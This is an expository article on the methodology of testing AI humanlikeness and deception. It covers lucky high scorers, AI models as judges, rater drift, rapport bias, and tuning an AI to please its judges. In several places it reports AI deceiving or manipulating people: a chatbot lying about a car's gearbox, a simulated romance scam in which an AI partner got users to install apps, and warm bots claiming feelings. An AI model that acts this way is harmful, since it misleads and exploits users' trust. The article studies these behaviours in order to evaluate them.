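When many people are tested, some will score high by luck alone. Suppose 10,000 people each judge 20 statements, and each person has a 53.6% chance of being right about any statement, the average in Klein and Epley's experiments. About 140 people will get at least 16 right (80%), though none of them is more skilled than the rest. If those 140 judge 20 new statements, only about two should reach 80% again. If thirty did, at least some of them would almost certainly have real skill.

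Some people may be "wizards" who are exceptionally good at detecting lies, but this is disputed, and the evidence needed is whether the best scorers keep doing well on new tests given under the same conditions. Even if a few wizards exist, a tester would have to screen thousands of people to find them. Giving ordinary judges better evidence is probably cheaper. For example, someone buying a car from a chatbot is more likely to catch it in a lie if a mechanic has told her what to ask about the gearbox.

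People clearly do differ in how well they recognise AI. Annotator 5 in Russell's experiments caught 93.3% of the AI articles in each of the five batches, which luck can't explain. Ramos cites an experiment with 250 people in which some were consistently better than others at telling real faces from AI-generated ones. Choosing judges by their past scores can therefore work well for a humanlikeness test but be almost useless for a deception test.

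Most of this research on lies concerns human liars, whose voices and faces may reveal that they are lying, whereas a chatbot that types has no voice or face. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) comes closer to testing deception by AI, because its participants judged whether AI-written news was true. They correctly judged 75% of the fake items and 66% of the truthful ones. That is better than people usually do at detecting a stranger's lies, perhaps because readers can compare news with what they already know.

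A chatbot that lies in conversation can adapt its story to the listener, so its lies may be harder to detect. The people being persuaded in Hackenburg's experiments were poor judges of honesty, but nobody had asked them to watch for lies during the conversation, which deception testers need their judges to do.

Software doesn't detect lies reliably either. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reports that the best of several models was right 64% of the time about statements that mixed lies with truth. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), one AI system was barely better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials. An AI lie detector that works on one kind of statement may therefore fail on another.

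### AI models as judges

AI models are cheaper than people and can read thousands of conversations without getting tired. Whether they can replace human judges depends on whether the tester wants to detect a difference or to learn if people will notice it.

In their speech test, Li and colleagues gave nine general-purpose AI models the same task as the human listeners. People were right 73% of the time, the models 45% on average, and the best model 63%. These percentages are hard to interpret alone. About two thirds of the test recordings contained a machine, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time. That judge would have recognised none of the human speakers, while people recognised 70% of them. The models called 62% of the human speakers human, but also about 64% of the machines, so on average they could not tell the two apart.

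Training made a large difference. After Li and colleagues trained another model on about 1,000 conversations and on people's ratings of features such as rhythm, emotion and excessive politeness, it was right 96% of the time. In Zhang's experiments, even simple AI judges outperformed people, but most of those judges had been trained for the task and the people had not. When the researchers gave a simple AI judge only as many examples as people had seen in an experiment with feedback, people did better at one of three vision tasks. A fair comparison between human and AI judges should give both the same practice.

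Recent general-purpose models need less help with text. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at recognising AI-written prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Conversations are harder. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked AI models to pick the human. These are some of their results:

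| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was the most accurate, at 89%. Its accuracy hardly changed when the AI had a persona, so the conversations that fooled people contained enough information to identify the machine. But GPTZero recognised ELIZA, which isn't a language model, only 59% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time. A tester who wants to find any difference between people and machines should therefore use several kinds of AI judge.

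The same accuracy makes these models bad substitutes for ordinary users. When the AI had a persona, people picked it over the real person as the human 60% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 41%. A company that relied on Claude's verdicts would wrongly conclude that people usually recognised the AI.

AI judges can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 take the same test as their human participants, which meant picking the human answer from a pair. These are the scores on d′, where 0 is guessing and a negative score means choosing wrongly more often than not:

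| Judge | Human answers against GPT-4's | Human answers against GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same AI model that wrote the answers | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but the AI judges went from being wrong about three times in four to being right more than four times in five. A company that always used its newest model as the judge could conclude that its AI was becoming easier to recognise while its customers were finding it harder. To follow a trend, it should keep the same AI judge from year to year and regularly compare that judge's verdicts with people's.

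GPT-4's strange result came partly from how it used length. Its answers tended to be longer than people's. It correctly tended to choose the longer answer when asked to pick the AI's, but it also tended to choose the longer one when asked to pick the human's. So a small change to the question can reverse an AI judge's verdicts.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured how much such details matter. He combined 11 language models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 AI raters, each of which assessed 189 interviews for signs of depression. He compared their ratings with a questionnaire that the patients had filled in themselves.

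Many raters were fairly good at ranking patients by how depressed they were. Yet two of these better raters, picked at random, disagreed on average 40% of the time about whether to flag a patient for depression. None of the 189 patients received the same answer from all 880 raters. Reversing the order of the lettered answers, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of patients flagged by 21 percentage points.

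Most of the disagreement came from differences in severity, or how strict each judge is. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked patients about equally well, but Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. Similarly, two AI judges in a Turing test could agree about which chatbots seem most human but report very different pass rates.

Testers can correct much of this by comparing an AI judge's answers with known ones. When Lin used 40 patients' questionnaires to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. A Turing tester could do the same with a few dozen conversations that people have already judged, which should bring the AI judge's overall pass rate closer to people's. Its verdict on any single conversation may still be unreliable, since 20% disagreement remained in Lin's study.

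Letting a person overrule the AI judge may not help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with advice from an AI model. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a judge finds a random lie more suspicious than a random true statement. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but people with its advice scored 0.76. A poor model scored 0.54 alone, and people with its advice scored 0.57. Testers who use both human and AI judges should record each person's verdict before showing them the AI's.

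## Do judges change as they go on judging?

Rater drift is a change over time in how a judge, or a pool of judges, scores the same material. Suppose a company tests its chatbot in January and June, and its pass rate falls from 62% to 50%. The chatbot may have become less humanlike, but rater drift alone could also explain the fall.

A single judge may become stricter, more lenient or just tired. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished between a rater's gradual departure from agreed criteria during a session and differences between sessions. For example, a judge might stop reading carefully after the fortieth transcript in a session, or come back a month later with a different idea of what sounds human.

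A pool of judges can change even if no individual judge does. Undergraduates were harder to fool than online workers in the five-minute Turing tests, so a company that recruits a larger share of undergraduates in June than in January may see its model's pass rate fall.

The public may also learn what AI sounds like. After six months of reading chatbot emails, people may recognise phrases they would have missed at the start. If the company wants to know how many people its chatbot fools now, 50% is the right answer. But if it wants to know whether an update made the chatbot more humanlike, the public's learning may hide the improvement.

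Judges' verdicts on real people can change over time too. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) expected judges to mistake more humans for machines as AI models improve, which would lower the pass rate of human witnesses even though humans had not changed.

### Separating the AI from the judge

Exam boards have the same problem, because an essay's score depends on both the essay and the examiner. Many of them use the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the two separately:

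log-odds of a higher score = quality of the work − difficulty of the item − severity of the judge

The odds are the chance of the higher score divided by the chance of the lower one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An item is whatever the judge scores, such as an essay's grammar or its argument, and high scores are harder to get on some items than on others. If there are more than two possible scores, the model treats each step, such as from 3 to 4, separately and adds a term for how hard that step is.

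In a Turing test, "human" can count as the higher score and "AI" as the lower one, and quality means how humanlike the chatbot is. Log-odds of 0 then correspond to a pass rate of 50%, 0.5 to 62% and 1 to 73%. With the difficulty set to zero, a half-point change in severity can cancel an improvement or mimic one:

| Test | Quality | Severity | Log-odds | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, old version | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
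| June, better version, same severity | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| June, better version, stricter judges | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| June, old version, more lenient judges | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |

The pass rates depend only on the difference between quality and severity, so collecting more of them can't separate the two. The company needs judges to score some of the same material in both periods. If June's judges read the January transcripts and call 50% of them human instead of 62%, severity has risen by half a point, because the transcripts are the same.

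The basic model gives each judge one severity for the whole project. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes versions that estimate each judge's severity separately for each period, such as an hour or a day. These estimates can be poor if a judge scores few items in each period.

Uto's own version assumes that a judge's severity is probably close to what it was in the previous period. This fits earlier findings that severity often changes gradually and that some judges hardly change at all. The model also estimates how much each judge's severity tends to change between periods, so a tester can see which judges are unstable.

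### Drift among exam markers

Exam markers commonly drift in severity, but the effect on results can be very small. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it drifted towards the mean. If strict raters become more lenient and lenient ones stricter, their average severity may hardly change, but an essay's score still depends on when a particular rater read it.

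Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, or under 0.25% of the score range, which was 432 to 582 points wide depending on the test. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, also found in simulations that changes in severity had a minimal effect on how test-takers were classified.

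These results may not apply to people who judge AI. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that large testing companies employ big pools of highly trained raters, many of whom make a career of rating. AI developers often hire crowdworkers or temporary staff. An exam's final score may also combine many items, so one rater's drift affects it less than it would a single verdict of "human" or "AI".

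Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers, on scales from 1 to 7. Some raters were consistently strict, others were consistently lenient, and one mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale.

In the raw averages, T5, which had learned from example summaries, ranked highest among the AI models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked above every other model, including T5, and above the human-written summaries.

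It isn't clear that the corrected ranking is the better one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, and a rater who is equally harsh on all 19 doesn't change their order, so ordinary severity can't explain much of the reshuffle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the statistical model to each source separately, because they could not estimate one for all the sources together. If a rater gave one AI model's summaries low scores, the analysis could treat this as harshness when the summaries were bad. They call their results a proof of concept, and they corrected for differences between raters but not for changes in a rater over time.

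### The same idea, three weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured drift directly by asking 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas in their own field and one human idea from somebody else's recent paper. The human idea was the same both times, which they did not know in advance. They scored every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, producing 7,938 ratings in total.

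The repeated idea's average overall score rose by 0.44 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. It was statistically significant under only some ways of excluding outliers. Scores on seven of the eight criteria also rose slightly, but none of these changes was significant.

Individual scores were much less stable than the average. The reliability between a person's first and second overall scores for the repeated idea was 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before they could be confident that the person's opinion had really changed. Some of the disagreement between judges in other experiments may therefore come from judges whose own scores would change if they judged the same thing again a few weeks later.

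The researchers' priorities seemed more stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each criterion, such as clarity or breaking with established methods, contributed to the overall score. None of these weights had changed significantly three weeks later.

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the AI system that chose which ideas to show. The system had generated 100 ideas for each participant and picked six for the first occasion using weights the researchers had set. After tuning, it predicted human ratings with about an eighth of the error of a version that weighted all criteria equally. It then picked six ideas from the same 100 for the second occasion.

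Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, but their ratings of the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points, without any tuning. Once Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.16, which was not statistically significant. Without this correction, a developer would have reported that the tuning had worked.

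On average, nearly three of the six ideas appeared in both selections, which would have made any improvement harder to see. When only the ideas that differed were compared, the raw gain was 0.57 points, but it shrank to 0.12 after the correction and was not significant either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift, but their data don't rule out a real gain. The 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the raw gain of 0.29. They also had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas twice, and those ratings rose by only 0.13. If that were the true drift, more than half of the raw gain would remain. The experiment shows that drift *could* account for the whole improvement, which is enough to make the developer's claim unreliable.

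The repeated idea came from a published paper, and participants rated it well above the AI ideas. Its score may also have risen because they appreciated a good human idea more after reading several mediocre AI ones, without becoming more lenient towards AI ideas. If so, it would be a mistake to subtract that rise from the AI ideas' scores.

A larger experiment could show whether the average drifted. Detecting a rise of 0.44 points with 80% power would take about 200 people if each rated one repeated idea, or about 50 if each rated four and a person's random changes on the four were independent.

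### Does practice make better judges?

Judges may also become more accurate with practice. In the 4,730 games analysed from Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test, interrogators were right more often the more games they had played. An effect this strong would almost never arise by chance.

Different AI witnesses took part at different times, so players may have met easier ones later. Comparing verdicts on the same witness removes most of this problem. These approximate pass rates come from the published counts:

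| Witness | Players' first games | Later games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best instructions | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-4 with another set of instructions | 43% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 15% | 24% |
| Humans | 63% | 68% |

In later games, interrogators were less likely to mistake either version of GPT-4 for a human and more likely to recognise real people. Growing suspicion can't explain both changes, because it would have made interrogators less likely to recognise real people. Interrogators were no less likely to mistake ELIZA for a human in later games, but only 39 of the ELIZA games were players' first.

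Even so, practice may not have caused the improvement. Players could stop whenever they liked, and 47% played only once, so the later games came from people who chose to continue. These people may have been better judges from the start.

Experiments in which people read a fixed number of transcripts avoid this problem. In the 2024 experiment by Rathi and colleagues, the students became slightly more accurate as they worked through their 50 transcripts, but the evidence was weak, since chance alone would produce such a trend about one time in 25. In the 2025 version, they found no improvement. Reading 50 transcripts clearly doesn't make students experts, though the 2025 experiment had fewer than half as many verdicts and could have missed a small gain.

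The students in the 2025 experiment did not learn whether they were right until the end. A judge who believes that slang proves a writer is human can read 50 transcripts without discovering her mistake. Live interrogators can at least try a new question if an old one seems useless. Researchers could test whether feedback matters by telling a random half of the judges the correct answer after each transcript.

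Testers need to allow for judges' practice even if it doesn't always help them. If judges call an AI human 50% of the time early in a session and 40% later, the system they judge last will seem less humanlike than an equally humanlike one they judged first.

### Checking for drift

Testers have several ways to detect drift or to stop it from distorting a comparison:

| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it can miss |
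|---|---|---|
| Repeating anchor transcripts | Detects a change in severity between periods | Problems with a new kind of AI |
| Hidden double scoring | Detects a judge who departs from the others | A change that all the judges share |
| Random order | Prevents practice or tiredness from favouring one system | Changes between sessions |
| Judging old and new systems in the same session | Prevents a shared change in severity from distorting the comparison | Whether severity has changed since the last test |
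| Recalibration | Brings judges back to an agreed standard | Changes among ordinary users |

Anchor transcripts are old conversations that a tester mixes in with new ones, like the repeated idea in the Duke experiment. Judges should not know which transcripts are anchors. If the same judges might remember the anchors, the tester can give them to new judges from the same pool, but this measures drift in the pool, not in individual judges. Detecting a fall from 62% to 50% on the anchors takes about 250 independent verdicts in each period, so a tester with only a handful of anchors will detect only a drastic change.

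The way a tester picks the anchors can make judges seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose January's judges called 20% of a chatbot's conversations human, at random. As anchors, the tester picks 50 conversations that they called human and 50 that they called AI. June's judges, who are exactly as strict, will again call about 20% of them human, so the pass rate on these anchors will seem to have fallen from 50% to 20%.

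*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows with similar examples that scorers can look stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending on which old exam answers are chosen. Choosing the answers at random avoids the problem. A tester who wants equal numbers of each verdict can use the paper's method if a second judge also read the conversations in January. For the conversations that the first judge called human, she compares the second judge's verdicts with those from June. In the example, about 20% of the verdicts in each set would be "human", so she would correctly find no drift.

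Anchors should also resemble the material that judges now face. ELIZA is a convenient constant comparison because its program never changes, but people who learn to recognise modern chatbots may get no better at recognising ELIZA. A judge's weakness with a new model may not be detectable with old anchors. Russell's expert, for example, recognised GPT-4o's articles but few of o1-pro's, so anchors written by GPT-4o would not have revealed the problem.

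Hidden double scoring means giving some transcripts to a second judge without telling either judge which ones. If one judge's agreement with her colleagues falls from 75% to 55%, she may have become tired or careless. But if all the judges become more suspicious over time, their agreement may stay the same or rise.

The best way to test whether a new version of an AI is more humanlike than the old one is usually to have the same judges assess both in the same session, in random order. If these judges are stricter than last year's by half a point of log-odds, both versions' scores fall by that amount and the difference between them stays the same. This works whether individual judges changed, the pool's membership changed or the whole population learned. However, the old version must still be available, and GPT-4.5 was not after OpenAI withdrew it. Saved transcripts can replace the old version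 for displaced judges, who only read conversations, but not for interrogators, who need to question the AI themselves.

Recalibration means showing judges examples with agreed scores and correcting them until they apply the standard consistently. It makes sense for trained raters who use a detailed scale, though the evidence that feedback prevents drift is limited. Hoskens and Wilson planned to compare feedback with a control, but the comparison was unsuccessful. Recalibration is a bad idea if the judges are meant to represent ordinary users, because telling them which transcripts came from an AI may teach them to recognise AI. A company whose customers have become more suspicious should recruit new judges from among those customers and accept the lower pass rate.

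## What does rapport do to a judge?

A judge with stable standards may still be swayed by a witness she likes. Rapport is the liking, trust or sense of relationship that a judge forms with the party being judged. Suppose an interrogator mentions that her dog is ill, and the witness asks its name and wishes it well. She may treat her liking as evidence, reasoning that someone so kind must be a person. She may ask easier questions because it feels rude to set riddles for a sympathetic listener. She may also hesitate to answer "machine" at the end because that would feel like a betrayal.

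Friendly conversation can also help a judge. Results from UC San Diego suggest that it helped undergraduates who could ask one another about campus life. Small talk is a problem only if it makes the judge less accurate, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

### Liking a program and believing it has a mind

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to attribute mental states to simple conversational programs. Rathi and colleagues trace it to a 1966 report by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA and found that many people credited it with understanding and empathy.

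Thinking a program has a mind is different from liking it. People can be fond of a car without thinking it has feelings, and some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because it seemed rude.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, who then talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions warmer or colder by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user, while the cold ones were formal. These are the average differences between warm and cold versions, in points out of 100:

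| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Whether AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Whether AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

A judge can tire of a chatbot and still come to think it has a mind. The warm versions led by 11 points on engagingness in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth. People also found the warmest version less appealing than a moderately warm one, yet their belief that AI really is conscious rose steadily with warmth.

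In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and warmth had no significant effect on their belief that AI is conscious. But they answered a month later, when a brief effect could have faded, so the trial doesn't measure how warmth affects a judge who decides immediately.

The helpfulness ratings suggest that liking an AI doesn't improve people's opinion of everything about it. But warmth did affect one judgment that had a right answer. Participants who talked to versions with no access to their earlier conversations still rated the warm ones 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing bias, although the AI's familiar manner could have misled people whether or not they liked it.

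### Clinicians who know the patient

Antidepressant trials have a similar problem. A clinician who interviews the same patient over several visits gets to know her and may want her to improve. Some trials therefore use central raters, clinicians who interview patients remotely.

*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) compared the two arrangements. A clinic rater and a central rater each interviewed every patient at the start of the trial, a week later and at the end, without knowing the other's scores. Both used a depression scale on which higher scores mean more severe symptoms. Patients could enter the trial only if the clinic rater scored them above 17.

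Among patients who took a placebo, the clinic raters recorded an average improvement of 7.5 points and the central raters recorded 3.2. Scores fell by more than half for 28% of these patients when the clinic raters scored them, and for 14% when the central raters did.

The timing of this difference doesn't fit an effect of rapport, though it looks like one. Clinic raters gave higher scores than central raters at the start, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly at the end, when the clinic raters had known the patients longest. Central raters would have excluded 35% of the patients whom clinic raters admitted. Among patients whom both considered eligible, scores did not differ significantly.

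Pressure to fill the trial is therefore a better explanation than fondness for the patients. An entry threshold lets in patients whom the clinic rater happened to score too high. Such errors tend to disappear at the next interview, even if the rater is unbiased. But clinic raters' scores were still higher a week later, so chance errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kobak worked for MedAvante, a company that supplied central raters.

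Other trials found no benefit from central raters. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) describes one in which a different rater interviewed the patient at each visit, without knowing which visit it was. This left little opportunity for rapport, yet the trial found no significant difference between a placebo and escitalopram, an established antidepressant. The trial relied on central raters for its main result, so it can't show whether clinic raters would have done better. In another trial, clinic raters detected the benefit of a drug combination and central raters did not, though the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

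Khan and colleagues also compared four trials at a single clinic whose own staff did all the rating. In two, the staff followed a structured script and outside experts reviewed recordings of the interviews. Patients on placebo improved by 11.5 points in those trials and by 5.4 in the other two, so supervision did not reduce the placebo response when raters knew their patients. However, the comparison involved fewer than 60 placebo patients, and the supervised trials admitted only people with more severe depression.

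These trials are weak evidence about rapport, but Kobak's results show the danger of letting one person both select and score cases. An AI developer's employee who wants a test to go ahead shouldn't both choose the conversations and judge them.

### Small talk before a job interview

Levashina and colleagues recommend eliminating, limiting or standardising small talk in job interviews, because people form impressions quickly and may then gather information in a biased way. The strictest rule bans small talk, a milder one allows only prepared questions, and an even milder one limits the time but not the topic. Only 5% of the 104 interviews in their review included any such rule.

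A 2010 study by Barrick, Swider and Stewart found that interviewers' impressions from the initial small talk were related to their later ratings in mock interviews and to actual job offers. This could be bias, but applicants who chat well may also answer questions well. Researchers could separate these explanations by having someone who had not heard the small talk score the answers.

Structured interviews seem to reduce the influence of charm without removing it. Levashina and colleagues report a 2009 meta-analysis of applicants' attempts to make a good impression. For what applicants said, the correlation with interview ratings was 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For smiling, eye contact and other nonverbal behaviour, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.30. In a typed Turing test, participants can still try to make a good impression through what they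 say, but not through nonverbal behaviour.

In structured interviews, ratings also correlated more strongly with self-promotion (0.26) than with tactics such as praising the interviewer or agreeing with her opinions (0.13). Being liked may therefore matter less to interviewers than seeming competent.

Interviewers tend to enjoy building rapport and may resent a ban on small talk. In a Turing test, a ban would also remove much of the conversation being judged. Prepared opening questions are a better compromise because they give every witness the same chance to charm the interviewer.

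### How quickly people feel close to a chatbot

People can begin to feel close to an AI within minutes. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. Some discussed small-talk questions and others more personal ones. Six people and Google's language model PaLM 2, playing six fictional students, had written the partner's answers beforehand.

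Participants then chose one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more the closer they felt to their partner. These are the average scores when they believed the partner was human:

| Conversation | Answers by a person | Answers by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Only the AI's lead on the personal questions was statistically significant. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. With only six people's answers for comparison, the experiment can't show that the AI would outdo people in general.

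Kleinert's participants felt less close on average when the researchers labelled the partner an AI, but their closeness still increased by about one point during the conversation. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), the label made no significant difference to how close people felt to a potential partner after reading AI-written answers. The label may have mattered more to Kleinert's participants because they took part in what seemed to be an exchange, rather than only reading answers.

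The people who read those answers felt closer to the partner when the answers seemed more humanlike. This doesn't establish that closeness makes an AI seem human, because people may instead feel closer to partners who already seem human.

Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send their partner money. Nearly half sent the maximum, leaving too little variation to analyse, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who felt closer were also more trusting.

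### Does longer contact make people easier to fool?

Longer conversations have not clearly made judges less accurate. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the untimed games in New Zealand did not significantly predict whether interrogators were right. The median game against the machine took about 12 minutes. But only one interrogator failed to identify the machine, so there were hardly any errors to explain. Interrogators also chose when to stop, and those who were unsure may have talked for longer.

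*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) found that people recognised a small Llama model with a human persona 44% of the time in two-minute chats and 71% of the time in five-minute games. But the longer games also gave interrogators a human for comparison, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct answer, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

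Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a recorded conversation and listeners' accuracy. But the listeners took no part in the conversations, so they had little chance to build rapport with the speakers.

All these conversations were probably too short for much of a relationship to develop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that forming a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study in which people's trust in a companion chatbot deepened over time, though people who distrust one may stop using it.

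The most worrying result comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment that imitated a romance scam but kept the conversations platonic. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% installed an app when it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample was small, and the partners recommended different apps, so some people may have preferred the AI's suggestion. Both partners had a week, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the AI's influence depended on the length of contact.

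### When rapport is part of the risk

Rapport can invalidate a test of humanlikeness but be essential to a test of persuasion. A judge's fondness for a chatbot is a source of error if the tester is asking whether anything in its answers distinguishes it from a person. But fondness may be how a chatbot persuades people to hand over their savings. After a ten-minute test with strangers, a tester could conclude that the chatbot is harmless when it would succeed after a week of friendly messages.

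Testers can measure the effect of rapport by randomly assigning half the participants to have a friendly conversation with the chatbot and the other half to spend the same amount of time with it on an impersonal task. The chatbot then makes the same request of everyone. If 30% comply after the friendly conversation and 12% after the task, the friendly conversation accounts for 18 percentage points. A tester who had banned social talk would have reported only the 12%. Detecting a difference that large with 80% probability takes about 75 people per group.

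Long contact does not guarantee influence. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly moved political opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation. But participants in that experiment used the chatbot for ordinary purposes, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that tries to befriend someone.

The same distinction applies to deception. A tester should let a chatbot be charming if she wants to know whether a car buyer will believe its lie about the gearbox. If she wants to know whether a careful inspector could detect the lie, she should give the conversation to someone the chatbot has had no chance to charm. Even a humanlikeness test should include rapport if the question is whether users of a companion app will come to believe that a real person is writing to them.

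### What the remedies cost

When rapport is a source of error, a tester can give the transcript to a displaced judge, who took no part in the conversation. She has no rapport with the speaker she is judging, but she has to rely on the questioner's questions, however easy they were. In the 2025 experiment by Rathi and colleagues, displaced judges were no better than live interrogators at recognising AIs, so five minutes of rapport had probably not misled the interrogators badly. However, the displaced judges may have gained from their detachment and lost as much by being unable to ask questions.

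A stricter arrangement would have the judge write the questions and a second person ask the witness those questions. The judge would see the answers but none of the social talk. This prevents both easy questions and reluctance to give a harsh verdict, but it needs two people for every game and makes follow-up questions slower.

When a test lasts several sessions, the tester can change judges each time, as in the escitalopram trial. A new judge has no loyalty to the witness from earlier sessions, but she also won't notice if the witness mentions a sister on Monday and claims to be an only child on Thursday. She may miss slower changes too. In Kirk's study, the gap in appeal between the warm AI and the cold one was largest at the start, so a test that always used new judges would exaggerate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run.

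New judges may also bring feelings about other chatbots to the test. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's perceptions of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they perceived an unfamiliar bot. This could affect many judges, since a third of Kirk's British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Testers should ask judges about such use beforehand.

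Shortening the sessions is the simplest remedy, but a limit short enough to prevent rapport might leave judges no time to question the machine properly. A five-minute limit would have cut off most of the New Zealand games, and Kleinert's participants felt closer to their partners after only 15 minutes.

Recording a judge's verdict before and after social talk shows whether she changed her mind, but the first verdict must come before any personal exchange. Kleinert's participants knew their partner's name, age, home town and subject of study before they first rated their closeness. The researchers based their main comparisons on the final ratings because the first ones could already reflect that information. An earlier verdict avoids this problem, but the judge has less evidence for it. She may also change her mind later for good reasons, so a comparison group should spend the same time on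 impersonal questions.

The easiest remedy is to ask judges how much they liked the witness and adjust for their answers, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 judges like a chatbot and 70% of them call it human, while only 30% of the other 40 do. The overall pass rate is 54%, but a tester who regards liking as bias might report the 30%. If the judges liked the chatbot *because* they thought it was human, the adjustment would remove part of what the test was meant to measure.

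Judges can also like a chatbot because it gives good answers. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI when it was more competent, as well as when it was warmer. Adjusting for closeness could therefore penalise a chatbot for answering well.

Testers can avoid guessing what caused the liking by varying the chatbot's warmth at random, as Kirk and colleagues did. They might give half the judges a warm version and half a plain version with the same information. If the pass rates are 60% and 45%, warmth caused the 15-point difference. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 170 independent verdicts on each version. Testers would still have to decide whether the warmth misled the judges or is part of being humanlike.

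## What happens when an AI is tuned to win over its judges?

Rapport can develop unintentionally, but developers can also try to please the judges. Rater-targeted optimisation means training, prompting or selecting an AI system to score well with particular judges.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to pass as human among undergraduates. It can train the chatbot on students' ratings, so that it gives more of the kinds of answers they like. It can write thirty sets of instructions, test them all on students and keep the one with the highest pass rate. Or it can have the chatbot adapt to each student during the conversation, for example by copying her slang.

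A chatbot trained on customers' ratings may serve customers better, so tuning an AI to win over its judges isn't cheating in itself. But a score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, including luck.

### The luckiest of thirty

Take thirty variants of a chatbot that all have a true pass rate of 50%, and test each on 25 judges. The standard error of each score is 10 percentage points, so most variants will score between 40% and 60%. The highest of thirty scores will be about two standard errors above the true rate on average:

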